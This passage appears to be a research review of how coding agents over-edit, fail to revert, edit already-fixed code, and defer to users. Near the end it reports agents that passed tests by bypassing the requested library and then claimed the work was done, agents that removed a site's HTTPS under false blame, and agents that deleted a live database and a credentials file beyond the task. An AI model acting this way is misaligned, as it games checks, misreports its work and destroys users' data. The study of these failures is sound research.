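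When Kim and colleagues submitted the five earlier versions to the benchmark, all five passed. The agents would have solved the tasks if they had saved those versions and gone back to them. But an agent can't see the benchmark's tests, so it would need some other way to recognise the good version.

Agents were no more likely to lose a near-correct fix in long runs than in short ones, so run length doesn't explain why they spoil good edits, although repeated unsuccessful editing was much more common in long runs. The classification is less certain than the five identical fixes because it relies on an automatic rule that compares each edit with the developer patch. However, a researcher who independently labelled 100 of the runs agreed with the rule's broad categories 90% of the time. The classification covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents revert a bad edit and succeed.

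### Removing a user's mistaken edit

An agent may also need to remove code that someone else has just added. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, using a framework called SWE-Touch. While an agent works on a SWE-bench Verified task, a simulated user edits the same code and sends a message defending the change. The edits average seven lines and look plausible, but they conflict with the task. In most cases, even the developers' fix fails if the user's edit stays in place.

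The software can make the same edit up to three times in a run, so an agent that removes it may find it again. Across nine models and 200 tasks, these edits lowered the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points. The table shows six of the models, and its last column covers runs that failed on tasks the model had solved without interference.

| Model | Success without the edits | Success with the edits | Failed runs in which the agent changed or removed the edit |
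|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |

Overall, 63.3% of these failed runs ended with the user's conflicting code still active. Models that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less (a rank correlation of 0.80, across only nine models).

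Keeping the code was sometimes reasonable, because by the third message the simulated user was telling the agent to stop reverting or rewriting the change. An agent that removed the edit anyway overrode an explicit instruction, which in other circumstances would count as exceeding the request.

Deference to the user doesn't fully explain this. Tan and colleagues also made the edits without telling the models, in tests of four of them, and success still fell, by between 1.0 point for GPT-5.5 and 9.5 points for MiniMax M2.7. Messages without any edit had no consistent effect. Edits that helped with the task changed average success by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself was not the problem.

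Removing the edit was often not enough. In a sample of 90 runs, the agent worked against the final edit in 64 and still failed in 18 of those. Opus 4.8 rarely kept the conflicting code in its failed runs, but in 37.9% of them it replaced the code with other incorrect code.

### Direct evidence on reverting

There is little evidence on how often agents revert a bad commit or abandon a failed attempt. In SWE-Touch, Opus 4.8 typically undid the user's edit with `git checkout`, which can restore an earlier version of a file, or `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside, and then rewrote the code. But it was undoing someone else's change rather than its own.

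Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, come closer to measuring what agents do with their own work. They analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models, tracking how far the code was from the nearest verified fix after each edit:

distance = 1 − (share of the fix's changes that the agent has made so far)

backtracking = current distance − lowest distance so far

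If a fix consists of four changes, an agent that has made three is at a distance of 0.25 from the complete fix. If it then undoes two, the distance rises to 0.75 and its backtracking is 0.5. Gupta and colleagues found that backtracking differs between model families even when their success rates are similar.

However, this measures the loss of good work. If an agent adds 50 useless lines and later deletes them all, the distance never changes, because extra code doesn't count toward it. A high score could therefore mean that an agent often spoils its own fixes, but a low score doesn't show whether it removes bad ones.

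Reverting a commit is sometimes the obvious way to repair a regression, a fault that an earlier change introduced. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) compares how well agents repair regressions with and without two aids, a history of small, separate commits and the results of a search for the faulty commit. These aids should make reverting easier, but they did not help GPT-6 Luna, which made 73 successful repairs out of 150 with them and 75 without. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Nemotron improved, but they also broke previously passing tests more often. The repairs are scored by test results, which don't show whether the agent reverted the faulty commit or patched around it.

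Reverting can also go too far. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes an agent that was partway through a rebase, which replays commits on top of a different version of the code. When the rebase stopped, the agent ran `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, and this erased notes. The fix was a script that runs before the agent's tool calls.

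## Editing when no change is needed

Reports of bugs that no longer exist are common, partly because several users may report the same fault. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) cites a study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of all bug reports.

FixedBench consists of 200 issues chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives the original bug report, but the developer's patch has already been applied. It passes if it leaves the code unchanged, which is called correct abstention, though it can still add tests, comments or documentation.

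Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B changed code unnecessarily in 35% to 65% of cases. (Vaughan's figure for GPT-5.3-Codex implies 32%, just below this range.) They did so even though the latest commit in the project's git history contained the fix and they could run the tests without installing anything. When the project also contained a test for the fixed bug, the share of cases in which agents correctly left the code unchanged rose from 65.0% to only 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to only 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

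Mehta (2026) ran a smaller test of the same kind in *Confident and Wrong*, with ten tasks and five runs of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of runs. Mehta counted any non-empty patch as an error, so some of the patches counted may have been harmless.

### The effect of instructions

Gloaguen and colleagues compared the bare bug report with three longer instructions. "Edit" tells the agent to edit the code to address the report. "Reproduce" tells it to reproduce the bug and then fix it. "Abstain or fix" also tells it to reproduce the bug first, but to report the result and change nothing if the bug is no longer there. The table shows how often agents correctly left the code alone. For the last two columns, the agents had no git history and had to install the project's packages themselves.

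| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6, no history or setup | GPT-5.4 mini, no history or setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Edit | 56.5% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |
| Reproduce | 65.5% | 47.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Abstain or fix | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 85.0% |

The reproduce instruction, which tells the agent to reproduce the bug and then fix it, made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini edit more often, even though trying to reproduce the bug should reveal that it is gone. The instruction gives the agent no stated way to succeed without an edit. The abstain-or-fix instruction does, and with it both models left the code alone much more often. It also worked for GPT-5.3-Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness, where correct abstention rose from 57.6% to 83.5%.

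The abstain-or-fix instruction did not make the agents worse at fixing ordinary bugs. On the original SWE-bench Verified tasks, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.5% with the instruction and 72.0% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5% with it and 60.8% without it.

### Partly fixed code

The instruction did cause harm when an earlier attempt to fix the bug had failed. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks where they had already applied an incorrect patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. The code in these tasks still needs editing, so leaving it alone is an error, called over-abstention.

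| Model and instruction | Left fully fixed code alone (correct) | Left partly fixed code alone (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of the partly fixed tasks with the bug report alone and 6.0% with the abstain-or-fix instruction. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 5.3% and 2.9%. Without the failed patch, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 27.3% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 24.4%.

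Both models left partly fixed code alone at least as often as fully fixed code. The two sets of tasks differ, and the bugs that GPT-5 nano failed to fix are probably harder than average. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the agents could tell a working fix from a broken one. The abstain-or-fix instruction seems to make agents more willing to leave code alone without making them better at judging when they should.

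Newer models have similar trouble with unfinished work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) started agents from code that another agent had submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. The new agents got the original request and no warning that the code was incomplete. On tasks from DeepSWE, GPT-6 Sol's success rate was 65.6% when it started from the original code and 33.5% when it started from the unfinished work. GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 68.9% to 15.4%.

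In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they started from the original code. In one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected an inherited encryption package, ran the project's own tests and submitted the work without changing a file, leaving 11 hidden tests failing. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agent accepts the earlier work as a guide to what remains to be done instead of checking it against the request. GPT-6 Sol was a partial exception, as it identified the fault in the earlier work and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 sampled failures.

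### Editing after finding the bug fixed

To find out why agents edit working code, Gloaguen and colleagues analysed Sonnet 4.6's runs on FixedBench. GPT-5.4 labelled the agent's behaviour from its tool calls and their output. On 50 runs that people had also labelled, 80.5% of GPT-5.4's labels matched the human labels, and GPT-5.4 found 75.0% of the behaviours people had marked. The next table covers runs in which the agent received only the bug report.

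| Behaviour | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the git history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Recognised that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

About three-quarters of the runs that edited the code contain no sign that the agent had recognised the fix. In the remaining quarter, about 9% of all runs, the agent recognised the fix and edited anyway.

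In 87.1% of the runs with edits, the agent fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one. Some of these problems may have been real bugs, though nobody had asked for a fix. In 47.1% of the runs with edits, the agent made an edit that didn't change the program's behaviour, although GPT-5.4 applied this label more freely than people did.

The instructions changed how often the agent recognised the fix, but recognition did not always lead it to abstain:

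| Instruction | Recognised that the bug was fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Abstain or fix | 81.0% | 80.5% |

With the reproduce instruction, the agent recognised the fix and edited anyway in at least 14% of runs. The abstain-or-fix instruction hardly increased recognition further, but it raised abstention by 15 percentage points.

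More reasoning made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained. Its rate rose from 61.5% at the lowest of four effort settings to 65.8% at the highest, well within the margin of error. The model scored 60.5% in the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, so two runs at the same setting differed by more than the runs at the lowest and highest settings did.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) found an even wider gap between evidence and action. It tested eight models on repair tasks in which the reported bug was absent. Depending on the model, the agent successfully ran code related to the report before changing anything in 66% to 96% of runs. But only 10.7% of all runs ended with an empty patch and a statement that the bug was absent. Qwen3-Coder 30B did this most often, in 30.4% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

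This standard is stricter than FixedBench's, because an agent that leaves the code alone without explaining why still fails. Some runs also failed because they went on too long, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still working at the cutoff in 54.9% of cases. Running related code is weaker evidence than recognising the fix, since the agent may not have tried the exact case in the report. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person, the success rate rose only to 11.5%.

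### Repeated refactoring requests

A refactoring request has no obvious end point, because a programmer can nearly always arrange code differently. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, used such requests to test whether agents stop on their own. They collected 50 short textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects of 1,395 to 2,065 lines, all in Java. A language model playing the user made ten consecutive requests to refactor each program, without saying what to change or why. The study tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

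The first round usually improved the code, and automatic measures of complexity and maintenance cost fell sharply. These measures barely changed in later rounds, so an agent with good judgement would stop by the second round. But the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. On the short algorithms, Opus 4.8 first declined to edit in round 3.2 on average and Sonnet 4.6 in about round 5. The GPT models typically continued until about round 10, and GPT-5.4 never stopped.

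Jiang and colleagues defined six signals of what they call over-compliance. The table gives examples of low and high average scores on the short algorithms. "Elements" are named parts of a program, such as classes and methods.

| Signal | Definition | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn before stopping | Lines changed up to the first round without an edit, divided by the program's original length | 8.2 (Sonnet 4.6) | 31.0 (GPT-5.4) |
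| Churn after stopping | Lines changed in all later rounds, divided by the original length | 0.4 (GPT-5.5) | 6.7 (Opus 4.8) |
| Editing despite a stop claim | Share of rounds with a claim that no change is needed in which the agent edits anyway | 4.0% (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini) | 36.0% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Rollback | Number of elements that the agent adds and later removes | 1.5 (GPT-5.5) | 13.0 (GPT-5.4) |
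| Reimplementation | Number of elements that the agent removes and later restores | 0.02 (Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6) | 1.32 (GPT-5.4 mini) |
| Returning to the same code | Average share of a round's changed elements that the agent had already changed in an earlier round | 3.7% (Opus 4.8) | 22.9–25.5% (GPT models) |

A churn score of 8.2 means that an agent refactoring a 100-line program changed 820 lines. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest but often started again. Its total churn, before and after the first stop, was 16.1 times the length of the original code, compared with 9.9 times for GPT-5.5, which rarely stopped.

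The figures for editing despite a stop claim are less reliable. Jiang and colleagues identified the claims with a keyword search that they had tuned to find rounds without edits. In 28% of the rounds it flagged, the agent had edited the code. The researchers treated these rounds as false alarms when they tested the search, but counted them as contradictions when they calculated the figures. In some of them, the agent may have finished an edit and then said that the code was now in good shape. The same problem affects the highest figure in the study, 71.7% for Opus 4.8 on the student projects.

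As in the studies of deletion, the agents mostly added code. On the short algorithms, Opus 4.8 added an average of 42.1 elements per program and deleted 6.6. In a separate test on a binary search program, more reasoning did not make GPT-5.5 stop sooner. A simulated expert who gave concrete directions prompted more code changes before the first stop, which is less surprising because there was something specific to do. Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds.

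*From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) reports that language models asked repeatedly to improve the readability of well-structured code made unnecessary changes at first, then mostly stopped changing it. But when prompts emphasised renaming variables and functions, the models did not stop.

### Three possible causes

The term "action bias" describes this behavior without explaining it. An agent may fail to verify the user's report and so never learn that the code works. It may have evidence that the code works but defer to a request that assumes a fault. Or it may have a drive to act, and look for something to change regardless of what the user said.

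When agents receive only a bug report, they probably make many of their unneeded edits because they don't verify that the bug still exists. In most of the runs where Sonnet 4.6 edited working code, it showed no sign of recognizing that the bug was gone, and agents made more unneeded edits when they lacked the git history or a working environment. But failure to verify cannot explain why telling agents to reproduce the bug made them more likely to recognize that it was gone without making them more likely to leave the code unchanged.

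Deference fits that result better. Sonnet 4.6 recognised the fix about equally often with the reproduce and abstain-or-fix instructions, but only the reproduce instruction assumed that there was something to fix. Gloaguen and colleagues call the behaviour "task-level sycophancy", after the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe or want. They also suspect that training contributes, because most training tasks require a change.

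Jiang and colleagues also attribute repeated refactoring to sycophancy. A drive to act would explain most of their results equally well, and the user did ask for every edit. Their best evidence for deference is the editing that followed an agent's first decision to leave the code alone, because nothing had changed except that the user asked again.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested deference more directly by blaming agents for problems their work had not caused. Each of the 365 tasks starts from correct work, and the accusation doesn't say what to change. Agents damaged the work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

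The agents could not have settled these accusations by checking more carefully, because the deciding facts were in systems they could not reach. They did have evidence for keeping the work, and the stronger models often found it before doing the damage. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no replacement security certificate, then removed the existing one and took the site off HTTPS. Accusations that invoked authority led to the most damage of any kind of pressure tested, as would be expected if the agents were deferring to their accusers. A rule requiring new, checkable evidence before the agent undid verified work cut the damage rate from 41.9% to 13.2% in tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3.

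Agents often left partly fixed code alone even though it was still broken, which is harder to explain if they have a general drive to act. They seem to rely heavily on cues about the state of the code, editing when a report describes a bug and stopping when an earlier patch looks like a fix.

The best evidence for a drive to act comes from tasks in which nobody says anything is wrong. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) shows agents a code change or a reported gap in a project's user documentation and has them decide whether the documentation needs an update. The instructions allow them to leave it alone. The table shows four of the seven models tested.

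| Model | Left the documentation alone when no update was needed (35 cases) | Edited it when an update was needed (82 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 95.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7% | 79.3% |

GPT-5.5 edited the documentation in 25 of the 35 cases that needed no update. Poor judgement might explain this, since deciding whether readers need to know about a change is harder than checking whether a bug is gone. Neither a false bug report nor a lack of permission to abstain can explain it. The models that edited least when no update was needed also missed more of the necessary updates, but GLM 5.2 made the right choice more than 80% of the time in both situations.

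## What training data, rewards and tests encourage

Over-editing, deletion avoidance and action bias appear in models from different companies running in different harnesses, so the models probably share the underlying causes. Researchers have suggested several possible causes: a bias in human text towards adding rather than removing, rewards that depend only on passing tests, tests that don't detect unrequested changes, and training tasks that always require an edit. Another possible cause is that raters prefer longer answers. Experiments have tested only some of these explanations.

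### How people overlook subtraction

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments on problems that people could solve by adding or removing something. One used a Lego tower whose flat roof rested on a single block at one side. Participants had to change the tower so that the roof could hold a brick. Each piece they added cost ten cents, and removing pieces was free. The quickest solution was to remove the single block.

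The Loh Down on Science's *Less is More* reports that about 60% of participants in this task added bricks, compared with about 40% of those reminded that they could add or subtract. UVA Magazine's *adding complexity when we should be subtracting it* describes the same tendency when people edited a document or changed a mini-golf hole. Participants also missed useful subtractions more often when they had only one chance to notice the flaws in adding, or had more to keep in mind. This suggests that people look for additions first and may stop before considering anything else.

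*More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter and colleagues, 2021) argues that the experiments favoured adding. The Lego instructions mentioned the cost of adding pieces but, in the version without the reminder, did not mention removing them. A toy figure in front of the tower drew attention to the side where only adding was possible. In another task, participants made green patterns symmetrical on grids where only 37% of the squares were green, which may also have encouraged adding. Fischer and colleagues still found it intriguing that so many different tasks showed the same tendency, and acknowledged that their objection to the grids does not explain why a heavier mental load increased the effect. Later replications broadly support the original finding, though one found a weaker effect.

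Overlooking deletion can't explain all the failures of coding models. The CanItDelete benchmark asks models only to remove code, so they had the reminder that helped people, but they still left code behind.

### From English text to language models

Models could have learned a preference for adding from the text they train on. Fischer and colleagues found 95 uses of "add and subtract" in a large sample of English and none of "subtract and add". They also measured how closely words are related, based on the texts in which they appear. "Improve" scored 0.22 with "addition" and 0.03 with "subtraction", while "change" scored 0.22 and 0.16.

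*More is Better* (Winter and colleagues, 2023) extended this work. According to the summary in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), it found that words for increases, such as "add" and "more", are more common in English than words for decreases. GPT-3 was also more likely to predict "adding" than "removing" after a verb of change, and the difference was larger after verbs of improvement. A request to "improve" some code may therefore suggest additions before the model has read the code. However, these findings about words do not show that the same imbalance affects how a model edits a program.

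In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) gave language models small problems based on those of Adams and colleagues. The table shows how often the models' usable answers added something, including answers that also removed something. The Llama 3.1 figure for the first task is for the 405-billion-parameter version, and the other Llama 3.1 figures are for the 70-billion version.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 |
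|---|---|---|---|
| Make "abb" a palindrome by adding or removing one letter | 99.5% | 100% | 97.9% |
| Make Lego towers of five and four bricks the same height | 76.4% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Change a sandwich recipe that includes banana | 63.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Improve a soup that already has 50 ingredients | 62.4% | 89.3% | 71.1% |
| Improve its own summary of a text (added words) | 1.6% | 40.8% | n/a |

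The exceptions include Llama 3.1, which nearly always removed a Lego brick, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which nearly always shortened its own summaries. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, lengthened its own summaries 59.4% of the time, and 75.1% of the time when told that someone else had written them.

Some of the differences may come from the wording. The Lego prompt asked for equal towers "using the fewest number of pieces". Adding or removing one brick makes the towers equal, but removing one leaves fewer pieces in them. "Abba" is also a familiar string. With "abab", the larger Llama model removed a letter in about a third of its valid answers.

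Uhler and colleagues compared how people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o made a pattern symmetrical and edited a summary. People and models all preferred adding to subtracting, and the models' preference was stronger. When subtracting took fewer steps, people added less often, while GPT-4 added more often. GPT-4o behaved like people on the summaries, but the number of steps made no difference to its answers on the patterns. When editing summaries, both models added more often if the instruction used a positive word rather than a neutral one.

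The newest models in these studies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, and none of the tasks involved code. The studies show that some language models, like people, tended to solve simple problems by adding something, but not that this preference makes current agents write longer patches. When agents over-edited, they often rewrote working code rather than simply adding to it.

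### What a reward for passing tests favours

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 when a patch passes the tests and 0 when it fails, GPT-5.4's 60-line repair of the off-by-one error and the one-line repair would both receive 1, so training would not favor the shorter one.

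Such a reward can even favour the longer patch. A model usually can't see the tests that will judge its work, and an extra check might happen to cover a case that one of them includes. Take two ways of fixing the same bugs, with numbers invented for illustration. Short patches pass with probability 0.80 and have an edit size of 0.05, while long ones pass with probability 0.83 and have a size of 0.30. Size here is the share of the code that the patch changes. If the reward also subtracts a penalty for size, then

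expected reward = probability of passing − λ × edit size

where λ is the penalty per unit of size. The two are equally good when 0.80 − 0.05λ = 0.83 − 0.30λ, which gives λ = 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12.

| Penalty per unit (λ) | Short patch | Long patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| 0.05 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| 0.12 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| 0.50 | 0.775 | 0.680 |

With any penalty below 0.12, training favours the long patch, even though it is six times as large and passes only three percentage points more often.

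Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If half the attempts in the example were short and half long, the average reward without a penalty would be 0.815, with long attempts averaging 0.015 above it and short ones 0.015 below. The difference is small, but training repeats the comparison over many tasks.

This argument starts from the fact that a pass-only reward gives all passing patches the same score, whatever their size. It also depends on whether extra code helps patches pass, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hidden tests sometimes check more than the task description mentions, which would reward a model for covering extra cases. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks also left more unneeded code. On Zhu and colleagues' short functions, however, the models that edited least tended to repair the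 most. On SWE-bench Verified, patches that kept old code behind a guard passed less often than patches that removed or replaced it. None of these comparisons directly tests the argument, which is about short and long patches by the same model for the same task.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) note in *Building to the Test* that some training methods reward similarity to a reference patch when running tests on a large scale is impractical. That kind of reward would penalise many unnecessary edits. The companies behind the leading models publish little about the mix of rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell how much of their training ignores the size of a change.

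### Changes that tests miss

A test suite could discourage unrequested edits if it checked that the rest of the code still worked. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined how well two code-editing benchmarks do this. EDIT-Bench has a median of four tests per task, and 14 of its 108 tasks have only one. Among the tasks they could run, the tests executed a median of 40% of the file.

Among 39 EDIT-Bench tasks whose tests leave many edited lines untested, 59% have tests that would also miss unrelated changes. Most of the 39 have low coverage by design. In 16, the tests inspect the text or structure of the code, in 14 they check only the outcome, and in 5 they replace much of the program with stand-ins. Such tests can confirm the requested edit without checking what else the model changed.

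One EDIT-Bench task asks for a new method called `save_table`, and 5 of the 12 best models also removed the existing `print_table` method without being asked. No model passed the task. If the tests had checked only for the new method, an edit that removed `print_table` could have earned full marks.

CanItEdit has more thorough tests, with a median of 13 per task that together execute nearly every line. Each suite was confirmed to fail before the edit and pass after it. But a test can execute a line without checking its effect, so these suites can still miss unwanted changes.

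The 59% figure is somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled what the tests covered, and the researchers checked by hand only the four tasks it called inadequate. The tests also come from benchmarks for measuring models and are not known to be used in training. If training tests have similar gaps, a model can earn the full reward while making edits nobody wanted. Ebrahimi and colleagues exposed a similar gap when they added deletion checks to SWE-bench tasks.

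### When agents can run the tests

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can use the scoring tests while it works. They gave GitHub's Copilot CLI a working interactive data table written in React and asked it to rebuild the table as a library of reusable components in Angular, another web application framework. A set of 222 tests compared the rebuilt table's behaviour with the original's.

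A component library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demo application. The agent could pass them either by putting the table's behaviour in the library and having the demo use it, or by writing the behaviour directly into the demo.

The experiment had three conditions. In one, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run the tests and see which had passed, but could not read their code. The instructions for one of these two included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the instructions for the other left out this warning and some guidance on how to work. Each model made three attempts in each condition.

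The researchers then checked whether the demo used the library for four features: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. That makes 12 checks per condition for each model.

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Features bypassing the library (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 |
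| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

Access to the tests led to nearly perfect scores, but the agents often did a worse job of building the library the user had asked for. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote the whole table in a single 1,758-line file and made no library, but its final message described reusable table components as part of the work. In the one GPT-5.5 run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it built a real library.

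The agent wrote 12 of the 20 bypassed features twice, once in the library and once in the demo. Ma and colleagues confirmed that the library copies did nothing by disabling them and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. When they disabled the resizing code in a library by Opus 4.7 that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

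Even when agents still produced the library, they tended to leave out work that the tests didn't check. Without access to the tests, Opus 4.7 wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in every run and included the file needed to publish the library, but it did neither in any of its six runs with access.

This is good evidence that access to a test suite can change what an agent builds, because the researchers controlled that access and kept the task the same. But they studied only one unusual task, with three runs per condition, and it involved building something new rather than making a small repair. They also studied the effect of having tests during the work, not during training, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether training with test-based rewards caused the behaviour.

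### Training tasks that always need an edit

When an agent finds a bug already fixed but edits the code anyway, it may have learned that leaving code alone is never rewarded, as Gloaguen and colleagues suspect. Tasks collected in the same way as SWE-bench's always require a change, because researchers keep only those where at least one test fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. An empty patch leaves that test failing, so it receives no reward.

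Adding some tasks with no bug would have limited benefit if passing the tests remained the only goal. The tests would already pass, so an unnecessary edit that broke nothing would get the same reward as an empty patch.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent's edits fix a real bug 70% of the time and leave working code passing its tests 95% of the time. If p is the probability that the bug is already gone, leaving the code alone earns an average reward of p, while editing earns 0.95p + 0.70(1 − p). Leaving the code alone is better only when p is above about 93%. If any edit to working code instead counted as a failure, editing would earn only 0.70(1 − p), and the threshold would fall to about 41%.

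A reward based only on passing tests could teach an agent to edit code even when it strongly suspects that nothing is wrong. This is an inference about training, because the FixedBench experiments changed only the instructions, and their results could also mean that the agents were simply deferring to the request.

### Preferences for longer answers

Models also learn from ratings of their answers, which come from people or from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings. If raters favoured longer or more thorough-looking code, this training would encourage extra checks and features even without any tests.

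Uhler and colleagues cite findings that give some reason to expect such a preference. People saw subtractive changes as less creative, and longer novels on award shortlists were more likely to win. But the three developers who compared patches for Zhu and colleagues nearly always found the one with less excess editing easier to review. Their judgements could differ from those of raters because they saw what each patch had changed. A rater who sees only the finished function might well prefer the version that checks its inputs. For code edits, this explanation is still a conjecture.

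Ratings could also encourage the deference discussed in the previous section. Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Gloaguen and colleagues, found that assistants trained on human feedback tend to favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. The same tendency could plausibly appear in coding, but Sharma and colleagues did not test for it there.

### Experiments that changed the training

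Researchers have tested two of the proposed causes, the reward and the number of deletions in the training data, by changing them when training a model. The evidence for the other causes is less direct, because nobody in these studies retrained a coding model on text with less emphasis on adding, on tasks where the right patch is empty, or on ratings that ignore length.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports part of the incentive argument. They trained a small Qwen3 model to repair code, and the reward affected how much code the model changed. Its average excess edit distance was 0.189 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.050 with a penalty for unnecessary edits. But the comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it can't show whether rewarding correctness alone made over-editing worse or only failed to reduce it.

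Ebrahimi and colleagues suspected that models keep old code partly because they get too little practice deleting it during training. To test this, they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way, except that one copy's data also included 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of the training text.

| Result | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
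| CanItDelete: succeeded | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| CanItDelete: left required deletions undone | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| CanItDelete: removed everything required, but made an invalid edit | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified: resolved | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| CanItEdit: succeeded | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| EDIT-Bench: succeeded | 39.3% | 39.1% |

A small amount of data made the model noticeably more willing to delete code. About half of the improvement in removing code came from successful edits, and the other half came from edits that removed everything required but also changed something they should not have. Learning to delete code therefore seems to be a separate problem from learning to leave the rest unchanged.

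The wider gains are harder to interpret. Of the added examples, 2,821 were repairs to whole projects, much like the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the higher score there might come from extra practice at repair rather than at deletion. A third copy trained on the same number of ordinary repairs would have helped to separate the two effects. The deletion examples also came from the same process that produced CanItDelete, although the researchers excluded the benchmark's own tasks. The model was also weak to begin with, and more deletion examples might do much less for one that already deletes well, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

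## Actions outside the requested task

An agent with access to a terminal can do damage that never appears in a patch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two cases. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records. In 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, using a Claude model, was carrying out a migration for a company called PocketOS when it ran a command that erased the company's live database. Nothing required the agent to ask a person first. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backup, which was on the same storage volume.

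### How the benchmark works

Qu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often agents act outside the requested task when the request is harmless. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

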